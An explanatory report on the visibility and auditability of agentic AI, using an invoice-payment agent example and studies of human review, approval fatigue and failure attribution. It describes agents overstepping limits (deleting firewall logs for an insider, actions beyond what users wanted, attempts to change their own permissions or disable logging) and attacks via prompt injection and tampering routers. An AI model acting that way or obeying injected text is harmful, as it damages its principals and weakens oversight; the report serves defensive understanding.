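# Transparency and Interception Risks of Agentic AI

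## What is agentic AI, and what does it mean to see what an agent does?

Agentic AI refers to systems in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, using software tools, to pursue a goal. Such a system is called an agent, and the person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The tools may search the web, run code, send email or move money. Agents vary in autonomy, which is how much they do without a person approving or directing each step. Computer scientists were already building software agents in the 1990s, but deployment of the current kind sped up from late 2023, once developers could get a language model to return structured requests to other programs as well as prose.

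A chatbot only answers. If a user asks how to pay a supplier, it lists the steps, and the user has to carry them out. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user as the chatbot's hands. It adds that the model never receives the results of those steps, so it infers what it is missing and can take the work in the wrong direction. An agent carries out the steps itself and gets the results back.

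Agency is a matter of degree. *Reckoning with AI Agents* (Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert), a report on an Oxford symposium held in 2025, places agents on a spectrum from a thermostat to a self-driving car. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines agency as the degree to which a system acts directly in the world towards long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to proceed. By this definition, a language model alone is not an agent, but it becomes part of one when developers add what the paper calls scaffolding, such as tools, memory and a way of planning.

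### The agent loop

Every agent of this kind runs a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the computer it is running on and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model either writes a final message to the user, which ends the loop, or returns a tool call, a structured request to run a program, query a service or change something outside the model.

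The harness carries out tool calls because the model cannot. After each call, the harness appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again, and the model produces either another tool call or a final message. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

Codex sends its entire history to the model on every pass, so the traffic grows with the square of the number of passes. If each pass adds *k* words, *n* passes send *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 words. An agent that gathers 1,000 words on each of 20 passes has collected 20,000 words but transmitted 210,000, and its last request contains everything it has read so far. OpenAI can avoid this repetition by keeping the earlier material on its servers, but Codex does not use that option, partly because some customers have asked OpenAI to retain none of their data. This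 limits what OpenAI stores but puts more data in each message in transit.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation nears that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read. Anyone who wants a record of what the agent did therefore has to keep one separately.

Many agents also have a memory, meaning notes or files that persist from one task to the next. Some can start sub-agents, which each run their own loop on part of the task. An agent may do this simply by calling another copy of its own model. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

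### How agents connect to models and tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard for connecting models to tools. The owner of a calendar or a database writes one connector, and any agent that follows the standard can use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits above 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year, though downloads are only a rough guide to use. An agent's own safeguards do not automatically cover connected tools. In Codex, for instance, the restrictions on file and network access cover the built-in command tool, but tools connected through MCP have to enforce their own limits.

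Agents reach the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel that one program uses to send requests to another. Many agents send their requests through an API router, an intermediary that forwards them to one or more model providers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists managing access keys in one place and spreading the load as the attractions of routers.

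Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption used for ordinary web traffic, protects data only between the two ends of a connection. A router is one of those ends. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the router closes the agent's encrypted session and opens a new one to the provider, so the full exchange exists inside the router as plain text. A router that checks the caller's key, picks a provider account and forwards the request works this way by design.

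### An example: the invoice agent

In this example, a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices from a mailbox, checks them against contracts, has a sub-agent check the bank details, and issues the payments. The finance manager gives it a standing instruction and a spending limit. The agent reaches its model through a router, and every network connection uses TLS.

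| Step | Possible record | Where the data is in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| The finance manager sets the goal and the limit | The instruction, its author, the date | The computer that runs the agent |
| The agent reads an invoice | The email as it arrived, with sender and time | The mail server; the agent's computer |
| The harness calls the model (repeated after every step below) | The prompt as sent and the reply as received | The agent's computer; the router; the model provider |
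| The agent compares the invoice with the contract | The query, the version of the contract, the result | The contract store; the agent's computer |
| The agent delegates the bank-detail check | Which agent delegated, what it asked for, what permissions it passed on | The computers of both agents |
| The sub-agent looks up the supplier and reports back | The lookup, the answer, the report | The supplier register; both computers; the router and provider, through the sub-agent's own model calls |
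| The agent issues the payment | The amount, the account, the approval or rule it relied on, the bank's receipt | The agent's computer; the bank |
| The agent reports to the manager | The message, next to a list of the actions taken | The agent's computer; the router; the model provider |

Data can be both recorded and exposed at every step. The two columns overlap heavily because a useful log of a payment contains the same account numbers and contract terms that a thief would want. A single request through the router can also contain more than any one row of the table shows. If this agent resends its history as Codex does, the request before the payment contains the invoice, the contract terms and the result of the bank check.

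### Visibility, explainability and auditability

Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. They propose increasing it through agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They preferred the word to "transparency", which has much the same meaning, because they thought "visibility" was somewhat more common among regulators.

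How much of an agent's activity is visible depends on who is looking. The deployer, the company that runs an agent and offers it to users, can by default see everything the agent produces. It can in principle also see everything the agent takes in, though it may choose not to store this, to protect privacy. A tool provider sees only the requests that reach its own service. In the invoice example, the bank sees a payment order but not the contract behind it, and the finance manager may see only a final message that fourteen invoices were paid. The router sees more than either the bank or the manager and is not accountable to them.

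Explainability is the separate question of whether a person can understand why a system produced a particular output, such as why the model judged that an invoice for "site services" fell under a maintenance contract. A company might have a complete record of which documents the agent opened and still not know why it made that judgment.

Auditability means that an agent's actions can be reconstructed and checked afterwards from reliable records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from accountability and auditing, two terms often used in its place. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether the system followed the rules and who was responsible if it did not. Auditing is the work of determining this. Auditability is the property of the system that makes auditing possible, and the paper breaks it into five questions that an auditor must be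 able to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted.

Each of these can fail on its own. A log may show that the sub-agent queried the supplier register but not what it asked or what came back. It may include the sub-agent's query but not link it to the agent that requested it, so responsibility cannot be traced back to the agent that delegated the task. Or it may show a payment but not that a policy check blocked the first attempt, so an auditor cannot tell whether the payment passed the check the first time or was a retry that got around it.

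Nian and colleagues formalize the question of compliance. They consider rules that a machine can check, such as "no payment to a changed account without a person's approval". Checking a log against a rule has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log has too little information to tell. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the outcome is always the third. If the invoice agent's log has no field for approvals, for example, it will not show whether anyone approved the payment, however many entries it has. They concede that the result is not deep, but it matters in practice because whoever designs the log decides in advance which rules anyone can later enforce. It also means that a system is auditable only relative to a list of rules, not in general.

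Other definitions are broader. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) includes an organisation's processes as well as the system's technical features. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions as well as its actions. It recommends logging traces of the model's reasoning, including the plans it rejected, whereas Nian and colleagues concentrate on actions such as tool calls, approvals and delegations. Actions seem the safer basis for a definition, because it is less clear what a model's written reasoning is evidence of. A bank's receipt, for example, is evidence of a payment whatever the model wrote beforehand.

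### Interception, hijacking and misuse

Suppose the invoice agent pays £40,000 into the wrong account. Apart from plain error, someone could have caused this in three different ways.

Interception is the unauthorised reading or altering of data in transit between a user, an agent, its model, its tools or other agents. For example, when an agent is paying a supplier, whoever controls a router between the agent and its model could change the account number in a tool call the model returns. The harness would then execute the altered call, even though the model's original call was correct. An interceptor could also read the data without changing it, in which case the payment would go through correctly but the interceptor would have the supplier's bank details.

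Hijacking requires no access to the traffic. An attacker steers the agent through what it reads, most often by prompt injection, which is text that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. A sentence in the invoice might be enough. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the invoice arrived by the proper route and the agent was supposed to read it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that it wrote with five partner agencies in May 2026, describes a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

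An agent's own operator can also misuse it deliberately. A dishonest manager could instruct the agent to pay a company that he owns. Every component would work as intended, and the fault would lie in the instruction. Chan and colleagues worry about misuse on a larger scale, because an agent that can complete a complex task alone removes the need for the expertise and accomplices that harmful projects used to require.

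Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an insider who asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider does not have permission to delete those logs, but the agent does, and it deletes them. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program induced to use its permissions for someone who lacks them. The insider is misusing the agent, but without its operator's authority.

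The distinction matters because different evidence exposes each problem. Detecting an altered tool call requires comparing what the model provider sent with what the company received. The company's own log would not reveal the change because, as Xie and colleagues point out, an agent cannot tell from the outside whether a router returned the provider's exact response or a substitute. For a hijacking, the investigator needs the invoice text as the agent read it. For misuse, the most important record is of the instruction and who gave it.

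### The claimed trade-off

A common view is that autonomy makes agents more efficient but also harder to audit and easier to misuse. Simon and colleagues report a version of this view from their symposium. Panellists argued that much of an agent's usefulness comes from its autonomy, and that rigidly requiring a human in the loop often defeats the purpose of using one, but that each increase in autonomy creates more ways to cause harm. Some participants instead described autonomy as a setting that designers can tune. Designers can reserve certain decisions for people, make the agent stop for sign-off at set points and require traces that an auditor can follow. Participants admitted that this is much harder for general-purpose agents than for narrow ones. These are expert opinions, given under a rule of anonymity, and they do not settle the disagreement.

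The claim combines two drawbacks that can vary independently. Auditability is lost partly because records are not kept. A clerk who pays invoices leaves emails and signatures and can answer questions the following week, whereas an agent leaves whatever its designers chose to store. A record could be kept for every row of the table above, so this part of the claim would hold only if good records were impossible to keep or cost about as much as the agent saves.

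An agent's exposure depends more on its access than on its autonomy. The invoice agent is a target because it reads messages from strangers and can send money. The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule this one out. Giving it less autonomy would reduce only some of the danger. If the finance manager had to approve each payment, she might catch a changed account number, but only if she checked. Her approval wouldn't stop a router from copying the contracts.

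Any assessment of the agent also depends on what it is compared with. Accounts departments staffed entirely by people pay forged invoices too, and their records are often poor.

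## What does autonomy save, and what does human checking cost?

Most measurements of what agents save come from software development. This work accounts for nearly half of the tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and programmers keep dated records of every change. Researchers often count pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the shared code.

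### Measured gains

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

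That figure includes whatever else was raising output across the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Two alternative methods gave smaller and statistically weak estimates of the effect of adoption, although He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company put no limit on AI spending and had many new code repositories, so He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry.

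Review became the bottleneck because the company's pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, doubling each reviewer's load. People reviewed more, but the company coped mostly by moving review to AI tools. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. People left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss security flaws or code that is hard to maintain.

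Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied whether the extra code becomes finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who took up AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Tools that suggest code as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

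Demirer and colleagues attribute this drop-off to stages that still need people, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. They inferred this from a model of production and did not time any reviewers. In the model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and their estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If code *X* and human effort *H* had equal weight at some stage (a simplification for this example), output *Y* would follow

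1/*Y*³ = ½(1/*X*³ + 1/*H*³).

Starting from *X* = *H* = 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unless people also do more, even unlimited code raises output by only 26%.

However, review may not be the bottleneck. Someone also has to decide what is worth releasing, and customers have to want it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in major app marketplaces but no increase in the total use of new apps, and faster review would not necessarily increase that use.

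Evidence on company earnings is less specific still. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey. Eighty percent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to it, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of respondents from large companies who said they were scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40%. These self-reports cover AI of every kind and do not show whether human review held earnings back. About a fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI, which is another possible explanation.

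Lower rates of human review also appear outside the company that He and colleagues studied. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users of AI account for it. Among developers running fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests that people produced with AI closed without any explicit review.

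### A simple model of review time

The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers. An agent performs a task in *n* actions and takes *a* seconds over each. A person reviews a share *r* of the actions, spending *h* seconds on each one, and the agent waits while they do. The task then takes

*T* = *n*(*a* + *rh*).

Suppose the task has 100 actions and the agent takes 6 seconds over each.

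| Review | Total time | The person's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | None |
| One action in ten, 30 seconds each | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Every action, 30 seconds each | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Every action, 2 seconds each | 13 minutes 20 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

Reviewing everything properly makes the task six times as long and removes most of the benefit of a faster agent. If the agent takes 3 seconds per action instead of 6, the unreviewed task takes half as long, but the fully reviewed one only falls from 60 minutes to 55. Skipping the review saves 50 minutes with either agent, which is 83% of the total time with the slower one and 91% with the faster one.

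In the last row, the person approves everything after a glance. This takes little more time than no review, but it nominally counts as full review.

The model leaves out the time people later spend fixing mistakes that nobody caught, so it makes the unreviewed agent look better than it should. It also leaves out the time spent waiting for an unavailable reviewer, and including that would make full review look worse.

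### When selective review works

Reviewing a tenth of the actions makes sense only if reviewers check the right ones. A review is worthwhile when the chance that the action is harmful, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer catches it and by the loss this prevents, exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time. If a reviewer for the invoice agent costs £30 an hour, a 30-second check costs 25p. If the reviewer would catch half of all bad payments and each would lose £40,000, checking payments is worthwhile as long as more than one in 80,000 is bad. A check each time the agent opens a contract would also cost 25p, but it would rarely prevent a loss.

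To review only some actions, someone has to recognise the risky ones before the agent takes them. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, suggest sorting actions by how hard they are to undo. Reading is at the low end of their scale, drafts and pending records that a person can still amend are higher, and payments and final submissions are at the top. Whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it.

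Two ways to bring in a person are checkpoints and escalation. A checkpoint is a fixed pause, such as before every payment, and suits steps that designers know in advance will need review. In escalation, the agent stops when it judges that it should not continue, for instance because two documents contradict each other. This suits problems that nobody could have listed beforehand, but it works only if the agent can recognize when it can't handle a problem.

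Few actions may need a checkpoint. In a sample of almost a million tool calls, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible. If the agent in the model paused only for that share of its actions, the task would take about 10 minutes 24 seconds. But Anthropic's own AI model classified the calls from limited context, and irreversibility is only one kind of risk. Software developers can undo an overwrite by restoring an earlier version of the file, but that does not help if the agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger.

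Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that sorts actions in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may read files and edit those inside the current project without asking. Most other actions, including running commands and fetching web pages, go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow them. The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees and allowed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

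In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Rules based on the type of action cannot determine whether the user has agreed, because a command that one user wants may be disastrous for another.

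Other dangerous actions look routine. The programmer Simon Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests. The program that fetches them also steals data. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. The invoice agent has a similar weak point. A checkpoint before payment would show the manager an amount and an account number, but the agent might already have matched the invoice to the wrong contract.

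### How people use approvals

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked by default for permission to run commands or change files, and users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a figure of 97%. A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when asked about the work as a whole.

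Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops.) Anthropic interprets these patterns as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

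The interruption figures support this only in part. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), which suggests that they were following the work. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. These figures don't measure how many interruptions prevented harm, or how many harmful actions went uninterrupted. Human involvement was also lower on more complex work. On Anthropic's API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones.

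In the most direct test of attention, commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests, a decline that engineers call approval fatigue.

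The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people might take more care with their employer's database. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published these figures when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its individual and team plans. Willison accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation. The experiment compares auto mode with people clicking through requests, so it provides little evidence about how auto mode compares with an engineer who carefully reviews one important change. Anthropic still recommends such review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

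### Whether routine approval is still oversight

An approval counts as oversight only if the person giving it understands what they are approving, has time to consider it and is willing to refuse. Someone who stops 5% of clearly dangerous commands is providing very little oversight.

Routine approval may even be worse than none, because it leaves a misleading record. Suppose the invoice agent's log records approvals, and the finance manager has approved all 300 payments this month, spending two seconds on each. An auditor checking the rule that a person must approve every payment to a changed account would find that the company had complied. The log would also make the manager responsible for a fraudulent payment that she had no real chance of noticing. Recording how long each approval took and what was on the screen would help the auditor judge whether she had checked anything.

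One remedy is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions, and the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with those. But a sound plan can still be carried out badly, so someone or something has to check the individual actions. Auto mode leaves much of this checking to automated monitoring, which has its own limits.

Anthropic argues that effective oversight does not require a person to approve every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. This is reasonable for a programmer watching an agent edit files, who can stop it and restore the old version. But a finance manager may see an agent's transfer only after the money has gone. Effective oversight of irreversible actions therefore requires the agent to ask first.

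### The dispute over full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its case on the claim that risks increase as people give up more control to an agent. It considers how increasing autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy, safety and security. For example, a simple system might choose the wrong tool, but an agent that works through many steps can build each one on earlier mistakes. People then have to find and fix those mistakes, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

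The highest level on their scale is a system that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. They argue that such a system could override whatever control people had kept, and so cause some of the worst harms on their list. They think semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

Mitchell and colleagues base their claim that risk rises with autonomy on a review of research and product descriptions, and did not measure how often harm occurs at each level. Their conclusion also depends on what counts as a predefined constraint. Coding agents already write and run code, so a ban on that alone would cover products in everyday use. An agent confined to a sealed-off test environment is still constrained, while one whose user has turned off every permission check is much closer to what Mitchell and colleagues oppose. According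 to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with every check turned off.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, agree that autonomy brings serious risks, but they treat it as a design decision. A highly capable agent can have little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action, and a simple one that only has a calculator can safely run all day unsupervised. They define five levels by the user's role:

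- An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with it.
- A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver is asked only about certain risky or consequential steps.
- An observer can only monitor.

On this view, developers should choose the level that suits the task, and high-stakes work that needs expertise may belong at the first level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, uses the same scale and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

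This is a good answer to the idea that more capable agents must be left to run alone, but a weaker answer to Mitchell and colleagues' main worry, because a setting protects people only if the agent cannot change it. Anthropic says auto mode's default rules block the agent's attempts to change its own permissions or turn off logging. Users can also change the setting, and according to the approval figures, many choose more autonomy than the designers' default. Requiring a person's approval also doesn't guarantee the human control that Mitchell and colleagues want to preserve if that person approves nearly everything.

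Safin and Balta add that the right level of autonomy depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only read may run unattended because it cannot alter official records, although it could still expose what it reads if it can send data out. An agent that can make payments needs closer supervision or narrower powers. Their guidance is qualitative, and they do not measure where the limits lie. Under this guidance, the invoice agent could read invoices, match them to contracts and prepare payments by itself, but could not release money to a new or changed account. The finance manager would then have a handful of payments to check each week, with time to telephone the supplier about each one.

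## Why are an agent's actions hard to trace?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a case in which planning, retrieval and execution agents work together to approve a payment or update a record, each making one limited decision. When the result is wrong, investigators struggle to tell which component or design choice caused the error. This makes it hard to assign responsibility or show that the company followed its rules.

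The invoice agent could fail this way without any attacker. Suppose it has to pay a supplier called Hartley Services and has its sub-agent look up the account by name. The supplier register lists two companies with that name, but the sub-agent returns only the first company's account number. Before the payment goes out, the harness checks that the amount is under the limit and that the account number appears in the register. Both checks pass, and £40,000 goes to the wrong company.

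The original request left out the supplier's company number, the sub-agent picked one of two matches without reporting the other, and the final check did not compare the account with the contract. Fixing any one of these problems would have prevented the loss, so no single component explains it.

### Causes that better engineering can remove

Agents can start secondary tasks and sub-agents, and can pass work along chains that operators do not always see. The finance manager deals with one agent. If that agent's sub-agent started a third agent to search the register, the company's log might list the three as unrelated sessions, and an investigator could not tell which invoice the search was for. This is a fault in the record-keeping, since the program that starts a sub-agent can also save which agent asked for it and what the request said. The six agencies recommend a unified log of all exchanges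 between agents and a recorded chain of permissions for each delegation. A company that lets its agent run any program could still miss some sub-agents, because the agent can start one through an ordinary call to a model.

Tools also do much of an agent's work, often outside the part of the system that the company monitors. The log might contain the query to the supplier register and the reply, but not which copy of the register the tool searched or how old that copy was. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that a compromised agent could use a tool to send data out unnoticed, and that a faulty tool could leak data by accident. The manufacturer can make the tools it runs itself traceable by having each one log its work under the same reference number as the agent's call.

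Even when the records exist, they may be hard to use. The six agencies describe agent logs as very large and often repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight. Some agents, such as Codex, resend their history on every pass through the agent loop, so a log that stores each full request will contain many copies of the same invoice. Engineers can avoid this by storing each document once and recording which documents went into each request.

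### Causes that would remain in a well-instrumented system

The manufacturer cannot add logging to systems run by the bank, the model provider, or the operators of the router and the supplier register. Each of these companies holds part of the record, uses its own reference numbers and decides how long to keep its data. If the manufacturer wants to know what the register listed on the day of the payment, it has to ask the register's operator, who may have no duty to answer. Contracts can reduce this problem but not remove it. A company whose clerks pay the invoices also depends on its bank's records, but not on those of a model provider or router.

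Human attention is also limited. Agents can work faster than people can monitor them. A complete log preserves the evidence for later, but reviewing it can take a long time. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had experts judge every step of failed runs and explain their judgments. Each expert took about 31 minutes per run, and the runs averaged 33 steps. An agent that spends six seconds on each step would finish such a run in 3 minutes 18 seconds, so this kind of review would take more than nine times as long as the work.

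Companies will therefore read logs closely only when a run seems to have gone wrong, and they may not know which runs have. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that a traditional program reports an error at the point of failure, but an agent can fail silently, and the consequences of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. The company might first learn of the Hartley error when the unpaid supplier calls a month later.

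Engineers often investigate a fault by running the program again with the same input, but an agent may act differently even when the prompt is identical. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks among them at random. The Australian Signals Directorate also mentions, as causes, differences in the surrounding text the model receives and changes in the environment, such as a register entry that someone has since corrected.

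Suppose the sub-agent drops the second match in only 1% of runs. The chance of seeing the error at least once in *n* reruns is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

so the company would need 299 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it. Even then, it would have learned that the agent can make this error, not what led to it the first time.

Saving every tool's reply lets engineers recreate the environment, but the model's random choices can still differ when they repeat the run. A good log already contains what the model wrote in the original run, so this randomness mainly makes it harder to establish why something happened and how often it will happen again.

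### How often investigators find the right step

Several studies have measured how often an investigator, usually a language model, can identify the agent and the step at fault from the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs. The paper found that models do better than chance but struggle to retrieve specific information from long logs.

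In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the difficulty comes from missing records. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, saving the full input and the output of each model call. Experts marked the component and the step responsible for each failure. The researchers then gave a model-based investigator different amounts of the record.

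| What the investigator had | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, inputs and details of the system's design | 66% | 30% |
| All of the above, and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

Better records helped considerably, and the inputs mattered most. Without the inputs, step accuracy fell from 30% to 19%. In the Hartley case, a log of outputs would record the account number the sub-agent returned, but not whether the sub-agent had received the supplier's company number. A company that deletes inputs from its logs to save space would lose this evidence.

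Missing records explain only part of the difficulty. Even with the full record and the correct answer to the original task, the investigator picked the wrong step in about 70% of cases. In one of the three systems, it found 8% of the errors that occurred early in a run, compared with 52% of those that occurred late.

Errors are even harder to trace in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs that averaged 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps after the original error. In one run, an agent planning a trip treated a nightly price for lodging as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected another mistake in the budget but missed this one. The best of six methods found the exact step in 24% of runs and the responsible role in 51%. Always naming the role most often at fault in each set of tasks would have identified the right role in 40% of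 runs.

The best method's accuracy depended partly on the model it used. On a subset of 200 runs, it found the right step 27% to 31.5% of the time with four of the five models tested, including 30% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 13.5% of the time with the fifth, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B. A simpler method, which gave the model the whole log at once, found the right step at most 17% of the time, with GPT-5.6 Sol.

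The annotators also disagreed about these runs, even though they were graduate students in computer science who had the complete history and knew how the task had ended. When two annotators examined the same run independently, they chose the same role in 66% of cases and the same step in 40%. In 38% of cases, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements and discarded unclear runs, but gaps this wide suggest that the question often has no obvious answer.

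The answer also depends on the definition of fault. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was not later repaired. In the Hartley case, that would be the vague request or the sub-agent's choice. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to a later component that should have caught the mistake but did not, so they would blame the final check if it was supposed to confirm the supplier's identity. Both rules are reasonable, and which one to use cannot be determined from the logs.

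According to In and colleagues, many failures have no single root cause. In 289 runs, three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% by just one. On this view, earlier benchmarks make models look worse than they are because they accept one answer and count other sensible answers as mistakes.

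To allow for this, the researchers scored models on how well they ranked steps by the number of experts who had marked them. Every model did better than chance, but on the longer runs the best model scored only 0.44, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random guessing scored 0.13. Some of the experts' disagreement may also reflect how strict each one was, since they could mark as many steps as they liked. A ranked list of suspect steps helps a developer decide what to fix first, but it is less useful to an auditor who has to say whether the manufacturer, its software vendor or the register's operator should bear a £40,000 loss.

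Failures are easier to trace when they have one known cause. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) compared eight tracing methods on 1,228 failed runs. Its own method found the step responsible in 31% and 54% of cases on two sets of natural failures, and in 57% to 81% on three sets with planted errors. The planted errors come from the Who&When Pro benchmark. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, so they knew which step was responsible. The higher accuracy fits the view that much of the difficulty comes from failures with several causes. However, runs in Who&When Pro are also much shorter on average than those in the original Who&When, and planted errors may be easier to spot.

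The same experiments show the limits of tracing a delegation chain, because giving the investigator a map of which steps depended on which had mixed effects. When Guo and colleagues also checked whether each agent had used its information correctly, accuracy rose by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs tested. For the Hartley payment, a perfect record of who asked whom would lead an investigator to the register lookup, but the investigator would still have to notice that the sub-agent had ignored one of the matches. The method costs an estimated $1.90 to run on all 1,228 failures, so a company could use it to suggest where a person should look first.

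### Comparison with a human clerk

None of these studies included a team of people doing the same work, so they do not show that agents are harder to trace than employees. Agents could be easier to trace, because software can automatically record its own activity, including the exact text of each document, query and reply. An employer could not record a clerk's work this closely, and few clerks would accept an attempt to do so.

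The table compares what an auditor could learn about the Hartley payment from a clerk in an ordinary accounts department and from an invoice agent with a complete log.

| What the auditor wants to know | Human clerk | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents the payment was based on | Emails and saved files, but often no record of which ones the clerk read | The text of every document that the model received |
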